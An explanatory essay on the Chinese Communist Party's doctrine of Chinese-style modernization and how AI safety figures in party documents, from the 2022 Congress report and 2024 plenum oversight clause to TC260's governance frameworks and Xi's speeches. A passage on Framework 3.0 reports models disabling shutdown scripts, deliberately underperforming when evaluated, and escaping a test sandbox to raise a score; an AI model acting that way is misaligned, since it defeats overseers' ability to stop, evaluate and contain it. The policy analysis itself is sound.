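# "Chinese-style modernization" and the place of AI safety in Chinese Communist Party doctrine

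## What Chinese-style modernization means, and where AI stood in it in 2022

Chinese-style modernization (中国式现代化) is the Chinese Communist Party's official account of how China should develop and why the party should lead that development. Official English texts usually shorten it to "Chinese modernization". Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, set out the full doctrine at the 20th National Congress in October 2022, and it remains current. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the overall theme of the party's October 2025 proposal for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, and China Daily's *Chinese Modernization* reprinted Xi's main speech on the subject in June 2026.

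Party leaders write their commitments on AI in the vocabulary of Chinese-style modernization, so knowing the doctrine helps people who follow AI safety understand those commitments. Some of the vocabulary is easy to misread in English. China is the chief competitor of the United States in advanced AI, and Sheehan argues in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that the risks its leaders see and the safeguards they build in will affect the safety of AI systems well beyond China.

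### From Deng's phrase to Xi's doctrine

The idea that China could modernize without becoming Western is older than the Communist Party. Decoding China's *Modernisation*, an entry in a critical dictionary of Chinese political terms, traces it to reformers after the Opium Wars who wanted to keep a Chinese "substance" while borrowing Western techniques. Deng Xiaoping gave the idea a communist form in *Uphold the Four Cardinal Principles*, a speech to a party forum on theory on 30 March 1979, in which he said China had to "find a Chinese path to modernization". His reasons were mostly material. China was poor, had too little arable land, and had more than 900 million people, four fifths of them peasants. But Deng also tied modernization to party rule from the start. He named four political principles as the basic prerequisite for modernizing, including the leadership of the Communist Party.

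For four decades the phrase was a minor one. According to the China Media Project, which tracks the party's political language, "socialism with Chinese characteristics" became the main slogan of the reform era, while "Chinese-style modernization" was never a slogan in its own right. That changed in April 2021, when *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, ran weekly articles under that title for a month. The editor's note to the first article contained the five points that Xi later presented to the Congress. In November 2021 the Central Committee adopted a resolution on the party's history, the third it has ever adopted, which presented Chinese-style modernization as the way to "national rejuvenation", Xi's term for China's return to greatness. The phrase appeared 11 times in the 2022 Congress report, by the China Media Project's count. The party wrote the goal into its constitution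 the same year.

### Five characteristics, with party leadership ahead of them

In the Congress report, Xi (2022), in *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*, defined Chinese modernization as "socialist modernization pursued under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". Xi then gave it five characteristics:

1. **A huge population.** China has over 1.4 billion people, more than all developed countries combined, so its methods have to be its own and its steps gradual.
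2. **Common prosperity for all.** Growth should reach everyone, and the state should prevent a split between rich and poor.
3. **Material and cultural-ethical advancement.** The country should grow richer and at the same time hold to shared ideals, socialist culture and its own heritage.
4. **Harmony between humanity and nature.** Development should conserve resources and protect the environment.
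5. **Peaceful development.** China should not enrich itself through war, colonization or plunder, as Xi said some countries had done.

Nine "essential requirements" follow, which turn the description into tasks. (The official English version combines the first two, so the list can look like eight.) The first three are party leadership, socialism with Chinese characteristics, and high-quality development, meaning growth that comes more from productivity and technology than from volume. The rest cover the party's version of democracy, culture, shared prosperity, the environment and China's role in the world.

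Xi added five principles for a period that might bring "dangerous storms". Party leadership again heads the list, followed by the socialist path, people-centred development, reform and opening up, and a "fighting spirit". In February 2023 Xi explained the order to the new Central Committee and to provincial and ministerial chiefs, in a speech since published as *Building China's Strength and Advancing Its Rejuvenation Through Modernization Drive* (2025). He argued that party leadership decides what kind of modernization this is, and that without it the project would "veer off course, lose its soul, or even result in catastrophic mistakes". By this reasoning, good governance of any new technology fairly clearly includes the party keeping control of where the technology leads.

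Chinese-style modernization has two stages, which date from the previous Congress, in 2017. By 2035 China should "basically" achieve socialist modernization. Xi's targets for that year include output per person at the level of a mid-ranking developed country, a place among the world's most innovative nations, self-reliance in science and technology, and a stronger national security system. By mid-century China should lead the world in overall national strength and international influence. CSET puts the end of this second stage at around 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

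### A slogan against the West, or a theory of development?

The party's argument runs roughly as follows. Modernization began in the capitalist West, so people came to confuse it with Westernization. Only slightly more than 20 countries, with about a billion people between them, have modernized, and Xi told the officials in 2023 that the Western ones had put capital before people and had relied on slavery, colonies and the plunder of nature. Developing countries that copied them after 1945 mostly ended in stagnation and unrest. China industrialized within a few decades, stayed stable and, since 2012, lifted close to 100 million rural people out of poverty. Xi concluded that the Chinese path works, that it is the only one for China, and that other countries may learn from it, though China does not intend to export it. Peking University's *The Blueprint, Connotation, and Primary Task of Chinese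 Path to Modernization* makes the same argument in academic form and calls the early Western route "uncivilized modernization".

Critics see the doctrine as a political device. The China Media Project interprets the claim to be different from the West as essentially a claim to legitimacy, and points out that party leadership is the first of the nine requirements. Decoding China stresses that the doctrine calls for modernizing industry, agriculture, the army and science but leaves out political liberalization. It also reports a worry among Chinese liberals that putting ideology above economics has removed the room for political experiment on which earlier growth depended. *Western Concepts as Symbolic Tools* (2025), a study of the party's language on modernization, treats the doctrine as one example of how authoritarian governments adopt Western concepts and give them new meanings.

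The critics are more convincing about the doctrine's purpose, since Xi's own explanation of why the party comes first is close to theirs. Xi's historical argument is also selective, because it doesn't account for South Korea, which industrialized just as fast and then became a democracy. The doctrine still has substance, since it sets dates and targets, and officials draft plans to fit it.

### *Anquan*, and three ideas the later texts rely on

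Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". A single chapter of the 2022 report covers both *guojia anquan*, which the official translators render as "national security", and *gonggong anquan*, which they render as "public safety". The ambiguity causes serious problems in discussions of AI. In English, "AI safety" often refers to extreme risks from very capable systems, including loss of human control. The Chinese phrase can mean that, but it can also mean the cybersecurity of a model or the removal of politically sensitive output. Sheehan gives the example of China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. The regulator's aim was to keep forbidden content from spreading and to protect citizens' economic and social rights. Some translators therefore write "safety/security" when the context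 does not make the meaning clear.

The same word appears in the formula "development and security" (统筹发展和安全), which asks officials to pursue growth and guard against risk together. The Congress report places the formula under the fifth principle, the fighting spirit. In the 2023 speech, Xi placed it under the balance of "vitality and order", next to public security and the security of the political system. The formula has no rule for when the two aims conflict. Xi called development the party's "top priority" in one chapter of the Congress report and national security the "bedrock of national rejuvenation" in another. Chinese policy advisers who discuss AI often quote an older party saying, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Anyone who accepts it can defend a faster AI programme as a security measure, though an official who wants more caution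 can cite the security half of the formula with equal justification.

The Party defines security broadly. Its holistic approach to national security makes the people's security the ultimate goal, political security the "fundamental task" and economic security the foundation, with military, technological, cultural and social security as pillars. Political security means above all the safety of the state's power, system and ideology. Under this definition, a chatbot that spreads hostile political ideas and a model that helps someone build a biological weapon are both national security problems.

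In 2022, Xi raised national security, science and technology, and the rule of law from sub-sections of the Party Congress report to chapters of their own, according to the Council on Geostrategy's *The 20th Party Congress*. Some of the new national security content concerned foreign pressure. No earlier Congress report had directly mentioned sanctions in the context of national security, according to *China's 20th Party Congress Report* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

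The party began using the term "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力) only after the Congress. In Marxist theory, productive forces are the human capacity to use and transform nature, and technology changes them most. An official 2024 study guide, translated by CSIS as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*, defines the new kind by high technology, high efficiency and high quality. The guide traces earlier rounds of change from mechanization in the 18th century to electrification in the 19th and information technology in the 20th, and lists AI among the technologies driving the current round, along with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. This gives AI an important place in a Marxist framework, where changes in production drive changes in society. The guide's cautions are economic. It warns local governments not to rush in all at once, inflate bubbles or abandon traditional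 industries, which still make up over 80 percent of Chinese manufacturing.

### Which party texts carry the most weight

The party governs largely through documents, and a sentence about AI matters more in some of them than in others. The Congress report and the party constitution rank highest. Formally, the report is the outgoing Central Committee's report to the Congress, which meets every five years. CSIS calls it "arguably the most authoritative document" in the system because it sets the official position on every major issue and the priorities for the next Central Committee. Snape's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* ranks it similarly.

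Next come the resolutions of plenums, the full meetings that the Central Committee holds between Congresses. The Hangzhou government's *What to know about key Party meeting* (2025) gives the formal position that the Congress and the Central Committee are the party's highest leading bodies. CSIS's *China's Fifth Plenum* places real power in the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee and treats plenums more as occasions for bringing officials into line. A plenum resolution is still authoritative, because the leadership uses it to tell the entire apparatus what it has decided.

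Five-year plans pass through two stages. A plenum approves a proposal, which CSET rates as "highly authoritative". The National People's Congress, China's legislature, then passes a longer and more detailed "outline". The outline ranks below the proposal politically but contains more of the ministries' tasks.

Below these, the order is looser and is more a reader's rule of thumb than a party regulation. The Politburo, the leadership body whose core is the Standing Committee, holds study sessions where an outside expert lectures and Xi speaks. CSIS regards these sessions as important signals of the leaders' priorities. The public learns of them from readouts, the official summaries that the state news agency Xinhua publishes. A speech by Xi carries great personal authority, but outsiders may see it late and only in part. For example, *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, printed the "main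 part" of the February 2023 speech in its first issue of 2025. A minister's essay is good evidence of how one ministry understands the party line, but it cannot bind other ministries.

A scholar's article isn't binding, but it may still matter because academics fill the government's advisory bodies and, as Sheehan observes, often have more influence on policy than American academics do.

### AI in the 2022 Congress report

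The 2022 report is therefore the highest-ranking text in which to look for AI. The words "artificial intelligence" occur only once in its fifteen parts, in the second section of part IV, on modernizing industry. There, Xi promised to cultivate "new growth engines" and named AI as one of seven, alongside next-generation information technology, biotechnology, new energy, new materials, high-end equipment and green industry. The passage contains no condition or warning about any of them.

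The military chapter also treats AI as a strength to acquire, though under another name. Xi told the armed forces to study "intelligent" warfare, the Chinese military's term for war fought with AI, and to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

Part XI, on national security and social stability, does not mention AI. Congress reports leave specific measures to later documents, but that can only partly explain the omission, because the chapter is quite specific about other fields. AI would have fitted in its list of areas that need stronger safeguards, which includes finance, data, cyberspace, biology, nuclear matters and outer space, or in its section on public safety, which covers workplaces, natural disasters, food and drugs, biosafety and personal information.

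The omission shows that AI risk ranked low in October 2022, though parts of the Chinese state had already considered it. In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology had published ethical norms that, as Sheehan recounts, included keeping AI "always under human control", and the internet regulator had begun to write rules for algorithms. Each agency acted on its own, and the norms were not binding law. The Congress also met some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, after which Chinese discussion of AI safety increased quickly. The Central Committee called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024, in the public safety part of its reform resolution, after food, drugs and biosafety.

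## The 2024 Third Plenum Resolution: AI as industry, as online content and as a public danger

The AI safety oversight clause takes up half of one sentence in a long reform programme, the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), whose full title ends "to Advance Chinese Modernization". The Central Committee adopted the Resolution on 18 July 2024 at its third plenum. The 2022 Congress report had described the country the party wants to have by 2035 and by mid-century, while the Resolution deals with institutions. Its 60 articles, in 15 chapters, cover the laws, funds and procedures that officials have to create or repair by 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic.

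In *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee*, Xi told the plenum that a group he led had worked on the draft for about seven months, studied 1,911 comments and made 221 revisions. The Politburo Standing Committee met three times to review drafts, and the full Politburo met twice. Because the drafting was so careful, it is reasonable to infer something from where a phrase appears. But a text that takes in requests from every province and department will also include items that matter more to one of them than to the leadership, so a mention alone is weak evidence of the leadership's priorities.

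### Four mentions of AI

The words "artificial intelligence" occur four times in the official English text, each time in a different chapter.

| Place in the Resolution | Official English wording | What AI is there |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8, economic development | One of eight "strategic industries" | A source of growth |
| Article 28, opening up to the world | A field for "multilateral platforms for cooperation" | A subject of diplomacy |
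| Article 40, culture | "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" | A source of online content |
| Article 51, national security | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | A danger to the public |

The industrial passage is the closest to what Xi had promised in 2022. It belongs to an article on "new quality productive forces", which ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* called "the hottest policy buzzword in Beijing this year". The Central Committee promised to improve "policy and governance systems" for AI and the other strategic industries. The purpose of these systems is to promote the industries, although "governance" could suggest safety rules, and the same sentence also provides for more funding of "industries of the future". The danger it addresses is that China might have too little advanced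 technology of its own. Xi complained to the plenum that the country still relied too heavily on key technologies that others control.

The brief diplomatic mention concerns the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment and infrastructure, and lists AI alongside energy, taxation, finance and disaster mitigation.

The passage on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video, is in the chapter on culture, in an article on controlling the internet. The sentence before it is about managing online public opinion, and the article ends with the protection of minors. So the party's worry here is what the systems produce and who sees it. The party also wants the products, which is why "developing" comes before "managing".

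The oversight clause, by contrast, is in Article 51, where it follows provisions on major public emergencies, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety and cybersecurity. These are mostly dangers that can hurt many people at once, and the state deals with them through inspections, warnings and emergency plans. The clause also covers AI in general, whereas the culture chapter names only generative AI. The Central Committee promised to "institute" a system for overseeing AI, which implies that it thought China did not yet have one. For everything else on the list, it promised to improve, refine or strengthen something that already existed.

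The national security chapter opens by calling security "a pivotal foundation" for steady progress in Chinese modernization. The Central Committee then asks that high-quality development and greater security "reinforce each other". On this reasoning, the party should prevent an AI disaster partly because it would interrupt modernization. This gives officials a good reason to regulate AI without questioning how fast the industry should grow, but little guidance on what to do if making AI safer would slow that growth.

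The articles on employment and science don't mention AI, though the science article promises "risk monitoring, early warning, and response systems" for the security of science and technology. Nine months later, a Politburo study session applied nearly the same words to AI. *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety group Concordia AI, describes the later wording as much more specific than the plenum's "vague" clause.

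Xi's speech to the plenum is probably the best evidence that the clause was more than filler. Xi summarized 60 articles in a few pages and mentioned AI only once, when he included the oversight clause under the heading "Balancing development and security imperatives". From the article on public dangers, he included emergency response and AI but left out food, drugs, workplace accidents, biosafety and cybersecurity. He may have chosen these partly for their novelty, since a speech introducing a reform plan naturally focuses on what is new. He added no detail about what the oversight should involve.

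### Translating the oversight clause

The Chinese clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, reads word by word as establish (*jianli*), artificial intelligence (*rengong zhineng*), safety or security (*anquan*), supervision or regulation (*jianguan*), system (*zhidu*). The grammar does not mark how the nouns relate to each other, so a translator has to decide.

The party's translators wrote "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". They chose "safety" for *anquan* and added "to ensure", stating a purpose that the Chinese leaves implicit. An English reader will think of engineers and officials making AI systems less dangerous. "Oversight" is a mild translation of *jianguan*, which the same translators rendered as "regulatory" where the Resolution deals with banks and markets.

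Sheehan translates this more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." This version keeps "safety" but restores the mention of regulation, which implies that rules could be compulsory. It also uses "a system" instead of "systems". Chinese nouns don't show number, so both are possible, but the singular suggests one national regime, while the plural leaves room for several agencies to run their own. The difference matters somewhat in practice because, as Sheehan notes, several parts of the Chinese state are competing to lead on AI governance.

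Press reports have also used "AI security supervision system". This translation is as correct by dictionary definitions as the others, but it suggests hacking, state secrets and political control, and a hurried reader could think it means a surveillance system that runs on AI.

The official translators handled *anquan* freely in the rest of the article. Within two sentences, they translate it as "safety" for food and drugs, "biosafety and biosecurity" for a single Chinese term, "security" in "cybersecurity", and "safety" again for AI. The article's title uses "public security" for a phrase that the English version of the 2022 Congress report translated as "public safety". The choice of "safety" for AI is therefore decent evidence of how the party wants foreigners to understand the clause. But Chinese officials work from the Chinese text, which leaves both senses open. "AI safety/security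 regulation system" is awkward English but probably the least misleading translation.

### What danger did the party have in mind?

Because the clause follows disasters, drugs and biosafety, Sheehan argues that the risks it covers should be large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. Sheehan also rules out "with confidence" that the clause is about content created by generative AI, because the Central Committee dealt with that in another passage. The China Media Project instead connects the two passages, presenting the oversight system as a step "in line with" the goal of managing generative AI.

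The text supports Sheehan's reading, since the passages are three chapters apart and one of them covers all kinds of AI. But the clause is in the same sentence as cybersecurity, so it could refer to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or a hacked model at least as plausibly as to an AI system that resists its operators.

Official commentary in the following weeks broadened the meaning. Sheehan reports that an explainer published with the Resolution mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", none of which resembles a natural disaster. An opinion article in *People's Daily* came much closer to what Western researchers call AI safety, urging research on "frontier safety technology" and on the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". The explainer is the better guide to the official meaning because it accompanied the Resolution, but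 the article shows that the Central Committee's newspaper was at least willing to print the narrower and more alarming interpretation.

On 12 August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, spoke to Xinhua about what the plenum meant for cyberspace. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he wanted stronger domestic models and computing power, wider use of AI, and standards for safety testing and emergency response. It lists leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property as examples of misuse. Zhuang was discussing the Resolution as a whole, so his remarks don't define the clause, but they suggest that the agency most likely to carry it out would separate content and safety less sharply than Sheehan does.

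Analysts also disagree about how much the clause matters. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in *AI Policy in China*, called it "one of the strongest public signals" that China's top leaders are concerned about AI safety. Ng cited the authority of plenum documents and the clause's place beside biological security and natural disasters. Ng also described favorable references to EU legislation on AI, the international safety summits and some American standards. The Resolution contains no such references, so they presumably come from official commentary on it.

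That commentary includes study guides, which teach party members what a document means. According to CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, two publishing houses compiled one such guide, one under the party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. In a passage on AI that the foreign press quoted in 2024, an official guide told readers to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" and linked AI to "the fate of all mankind".

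Those who believe the concern is real point mainly to the audience. Guides of this kind are for the Chinese officials who will have to carry out the policy, so diplomats gain little from using them to flatter foreigners. The advice also conflicts with the older saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

Sceptics answer that Xi has warned for years against growth without security, in finance and property as much as in technology, and that many sentences in party documents serve mainly to show later that the party had thought of everything. Some also draw the opposite conclusion from AI's placement. They argue that if AI is listed with epidemics and floods, it is just one more worthy concern, and nobody needs to act on it soon.

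The sceptics are probably right about the sentence on growth, which would fit into almost any speech on the economy. They are less persuasive about the list, because the Chinese state devotes money and staff to food safety and disaster relief. The phrase about the fate of mankind is also harder to explain as economic routine. But a study guide can't commit the party to more than the Resolution does, and the fact that Xi mentioned the oversight clause at the plenum is better evidence than either fragment.

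### The AI Safety Governance Framework

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration. On 9 September 2024, less than eight weeks after the plenum, it published a framework that gave the most detailed official account of AI risk China had yet produced. The China Media Project took the framework as a first look at the system the plenum had called for.

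TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came at the right time to be a response to the plenum, but its stated purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for international use that Xi had announced in October 2023. TC260 supplied an English text and hoped to build agreement among governments, international organizations and companies. If the committee had meant to report a plenum task as done, it would surely have cited the plenum. The framework looks more like a project already under way that also happened to serve the clause.

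TC260 sorted the risks into two groups. "Inherent" risks come from the technology itself and are divided into those of models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. "Application" risks come from use or misuse and are divided into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The list is broad enough to include the dangers that each side in the argument over the clause emphasizes. It covers false answers, discrimination, leaked state secrets, help with biological weapons and foreign attempts to cut off China's AI supply chain. Near the end, TC260 wrote that an AI system might one day acquire resources, reproduce itself and compete with humans for control.

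Concordia AI found that the framework's technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at the extreme risks it described, although TC260 called for research on how models reach their answers and for sharing information about accidents. The China Media Project described the framework as "a roadmap — or even a wishlist" and stressed that it was not binding law. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the framework in its entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* as applying mainly to the private sector and not to government. The framework would therefore do little to restrain a state agency that deploys AI.

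A second version followed in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it discussed lost demand for labour much more fully and added a warning that open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Carnegie was less impressed by the proposed countermeasure, a general call to assess such flaws better.

TC260 released the current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits the framework to "the Chinese government", which overstates its rank. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration.

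Version 3.0 divides risks into three classes: inherent risks, application risks, and secondary risks to society, which include AI escaping human control. It gives much more space than earlier versions did to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In a separate box, TC260 describes industry reports of behaviour that developers did not intend. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after an order to stop. Others recognized that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse. In at least one case, a model broke out of its isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise its score. In the preface, TC260 also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and asks whether humans will be able to foresee and control where that leads.

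The framework gives extreme risks far more prominence than the single clause of 2024 did, and its governing principles now include loss of control. TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xi had listed the same four elements in July 2026. TC260 also proposes work on shared international rules for catastrophic AI risks. Yet the opening statement of principles calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and *anquan* still covers more than extreme risks, since the framework counts other countries' export controls among the inherent risks.

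### Is there an AI safety law?

No single Chinese law yet sets up an oversight system for AI safety, and the framework remains guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a standard when they examine a company. That gives firms a reason to follow it, though ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

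China has binding rules on AI, but the early ones mostly concern content. The Cyberspace Administration regulated algorithms and deepfakes, then generative AI. Five days after the first AI Safety Governance Framework appeared, the agency published draft rules on labelling AI-generated material. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed in 2025 that the agency did not rush into new binding law after the generative AI rules and kept its influence through yearly updates to the framework. The China Media Project describes the approach as "small incisions", narrow measures that officials can revise as the technology changes.

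The legislature has moved slowly too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* concluded from the 2025 legislative plans that there was "no rush to pass an AI Law", though the subject stayed on the agenda. The same issue reported that China's first national standards on AI security dealt more with current harms than with emerging extreme risks. *AI Safety in China #23* reported that lawmakers added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law later in 2025, but the clause created no new binding duties.

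Part of the reason may be that official advisers don't regard the most extreme danger, losing control of AI, as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, which accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low governance priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. TC260's box on models that disable their own shutdown scripts suggests that this judgement may change.

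As of October 2026, the latest item in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* about a comprehensive AI law was on experts' drafts, which have no legal force. The Central Committee's 2029 deadline leaves about three years for the legislature to pass such a law, or for regulators to keep building the oversight system from standards and amendments.

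## What Xi Jinping has said about AI risk, from 2018 to 2026

The oversight clause of 2024 did not specify which dangers the party had in mind. Xi's own statements are the best place to look for an answer. The four most important are two he made to the Politburo and two he addressed to foreign governments.

| Statement | Audience | Aims put first | Words for risk | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
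| Politburo study session, October 2018 | Party leaders and officials | A lead in core technology, new sources of growth | "potential risks" | Risk analysis, research on law and ethics, new laws |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Foreign governments | Human well-being, respect for national sovereignty | "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" | Testing by level of risk, traceable systems, ethical review, laws |
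| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Party leaders and officials | Self-reliance, practical application | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | Faster lawmaking, monitoring, early warning, emergency response |
| World AI Conference speech, July 2026 | Foreign leaders, with the Chinese public listening | Openness, innovation | "inherent and secondary risks", "loss of control" | The 2025 measures, plus steps to forestall loss of control |

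### "Controllable" in 2018

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, just over a year after the government published a national AI plan. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture. According to the readout, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi called AI a "strategic handhold" in the global competition over science and technology and wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands".

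Xi raised risk near the end, in a paragraph on welfare and social governance, soon after an instruction to use more AI in public security. He asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). He also asked for research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems.

Senior leaders repeated the three adjectives for years. Sheehan argues that, in context, they referred more to national security and sovereign control over AI than to the technical safety of the systems. The 2018 readout fits that interpretation, since much of it concerns dependence on foreign technology. Xi used "controllable" more clearly in this sense in 2025, when he called for AI hardware and software that are 自主可控, "autonomously controllable". DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*,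 a forum of specialists, explains that the first half of the phrase means free of problematic foreign dependencies. A chip free of such dependencies can still run a dangerous model.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in the same forum, instead cite the 2018 phrase as an early mention of AI safety. The phrase is loose enough to fit both meanings, so it is weak evidence for either. English translations can also suggest a change in wording that did not happen. Xi used the same three Chinese words each time, but DigiChina wrote "secure" in 2018, CSET wrote "safety" in 2025, and the official translators of the 2026 speech wrote "safe, secure and controllable".

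### How "always under human control" reached Xi

The second phrase is more specific, and its history is easier to trace. In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, used it in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). There it follows a list of people's rights to accept or refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction, and terminate an AI system's operation at any time, so control belongs mainly to the person interacting with the system.

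Two years later, Xi began using the phrase in diplomacy. He announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Within a week, China's ambassador to the United Nations had asked for it to be circulated to the General Assembly.

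The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven proposals. The first is to take a people-centred approach, and the second is to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws. The fourth is to oppose "exclusive groups" and the disruption of AI supply chains, evidently a reference to American restrictions on chips. Under the fifth, AI should be tested according to its level of risk, and "R&D entities", meaning developers, should keep it under human control and make it easier to explain, predict and trace.

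Sheehan thinks the Initiative turned one ministry's soft guidance into a principle that the top leadership endorsed. The Initiative does seem to rank higher, but like the guidance, it has no enforcement. China also had other reasons to issue it. Sheehan reports that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international AI governance.

### The April 2025 study session

The Politburo held another session on AI on 25 April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention. The session's assigned subject was strengthening AI's "development and supervision", whereas the 2018 subject had been the state and trends of AI development, with no mention of oversight.

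In CSET's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the headline still leads with instructions to officials to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". Xi began with the need to "win superiority" in AI through basic research, advanced chips and foundational software. He then discussed China's advantages in data and industry, followed by computing power, public money and talent. Danger comes up only in the fifth of the readout's six paragraphs on his speech.

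There Xi said that AI brings an "unprecedented opportunity for development" and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and to build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The paragraph ends with the familiar call for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. Xi gave no example of a risk. The last paragraph concerns foreign policy, namely help for developing countries and shared global rules.

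Officials prepare these sessions carefully, so slight changes of wording matter. ChinaTalk reports that one earlier lecturer prepared for over three months and that there can be three dress rehearsals. It also says that sessions usually settle and broadcast the leader's view and seldom introduce new policy, though ministries sometimes quote them later. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain cited a 2019 session.

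The DigiChina contributors disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the risk passage Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" and expected regulation soon. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The readout doesn't mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specializes in computer vision, not in the models then making news.

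Other contributors focused more on the paragraphs about industry. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society interpreted the call for domestic chips as a response to American export controls, which he thinks Chinese leaders probably see as part of an existential threat. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China hopes to compete through wide adoption of AI rather than a race to AGI.

Wagner and Zhou took a position between Singer and Toner. They noted that Chinese leaders had never before described AI risks as "unprecedented", and that documents of this rank usually give safety a sentence or two, not a paragraph. But the 2021 norms and a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan already referred to similar mechanisms. They argued that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. Events since then mostly support them, because the AI clause that lawmakers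 added to the Cybersecurity Law later in 2025 fell well short of what Singer's reading would suggest.

ChinaTalk found the choice of lecturers somewhat encouraging because both men have spoken about AI's dangers. Gao Wen co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI that, according to Sheehan, warned that an "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophic by default. But the paper appeared in 2021, three years after Gao's lecture, so it is little evidence of what the Politburo heard in 2018. ChinaTalk also doubted there would be follow-through, noting that the 2024 oversight clause had so far produced nothing of substance.

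On a smaller point, Singer thought that Xi had borrowed the term "global public good" from a 2024 statement on AI safety by Chinese and Western scientists. ChinaTalk replied that Xi had said "international" (国际), and that Xinhua's English service had mistranslated it. The scientists meant that safety research benefits everyone, whereas Xi was describing the benefits of AI itself, in a passage about helping poorer countries build their capabilities. ChinaTalk's argument is stronger. In 2026 Xi again spoke of "international public goods", and his examples were mostly plans and organizations for spreading AI.

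### The Shanghai speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time. Outsiders had known his longest remarks on AI only through summaries, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. This time they had a full text. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, opened with questions that included "How to get along with thinking machines?" and then offered four observations:

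1. **Openness and innovation.** Countries should encourage open-source AI, share their work and apply the technology across all industries.
2. **Risk and control.** Countries should strengthen their awareness of risk and keep AI "secure and controllable".
3. **Respect for civilizations.** AI should not erode the diversity of the world's cultures, and humanity's common values should shape its values.
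4. **Global governance.** Countries should work through the United Nations, align their rules and standards, and help the Global South so that AI does not create "new historical injustice".

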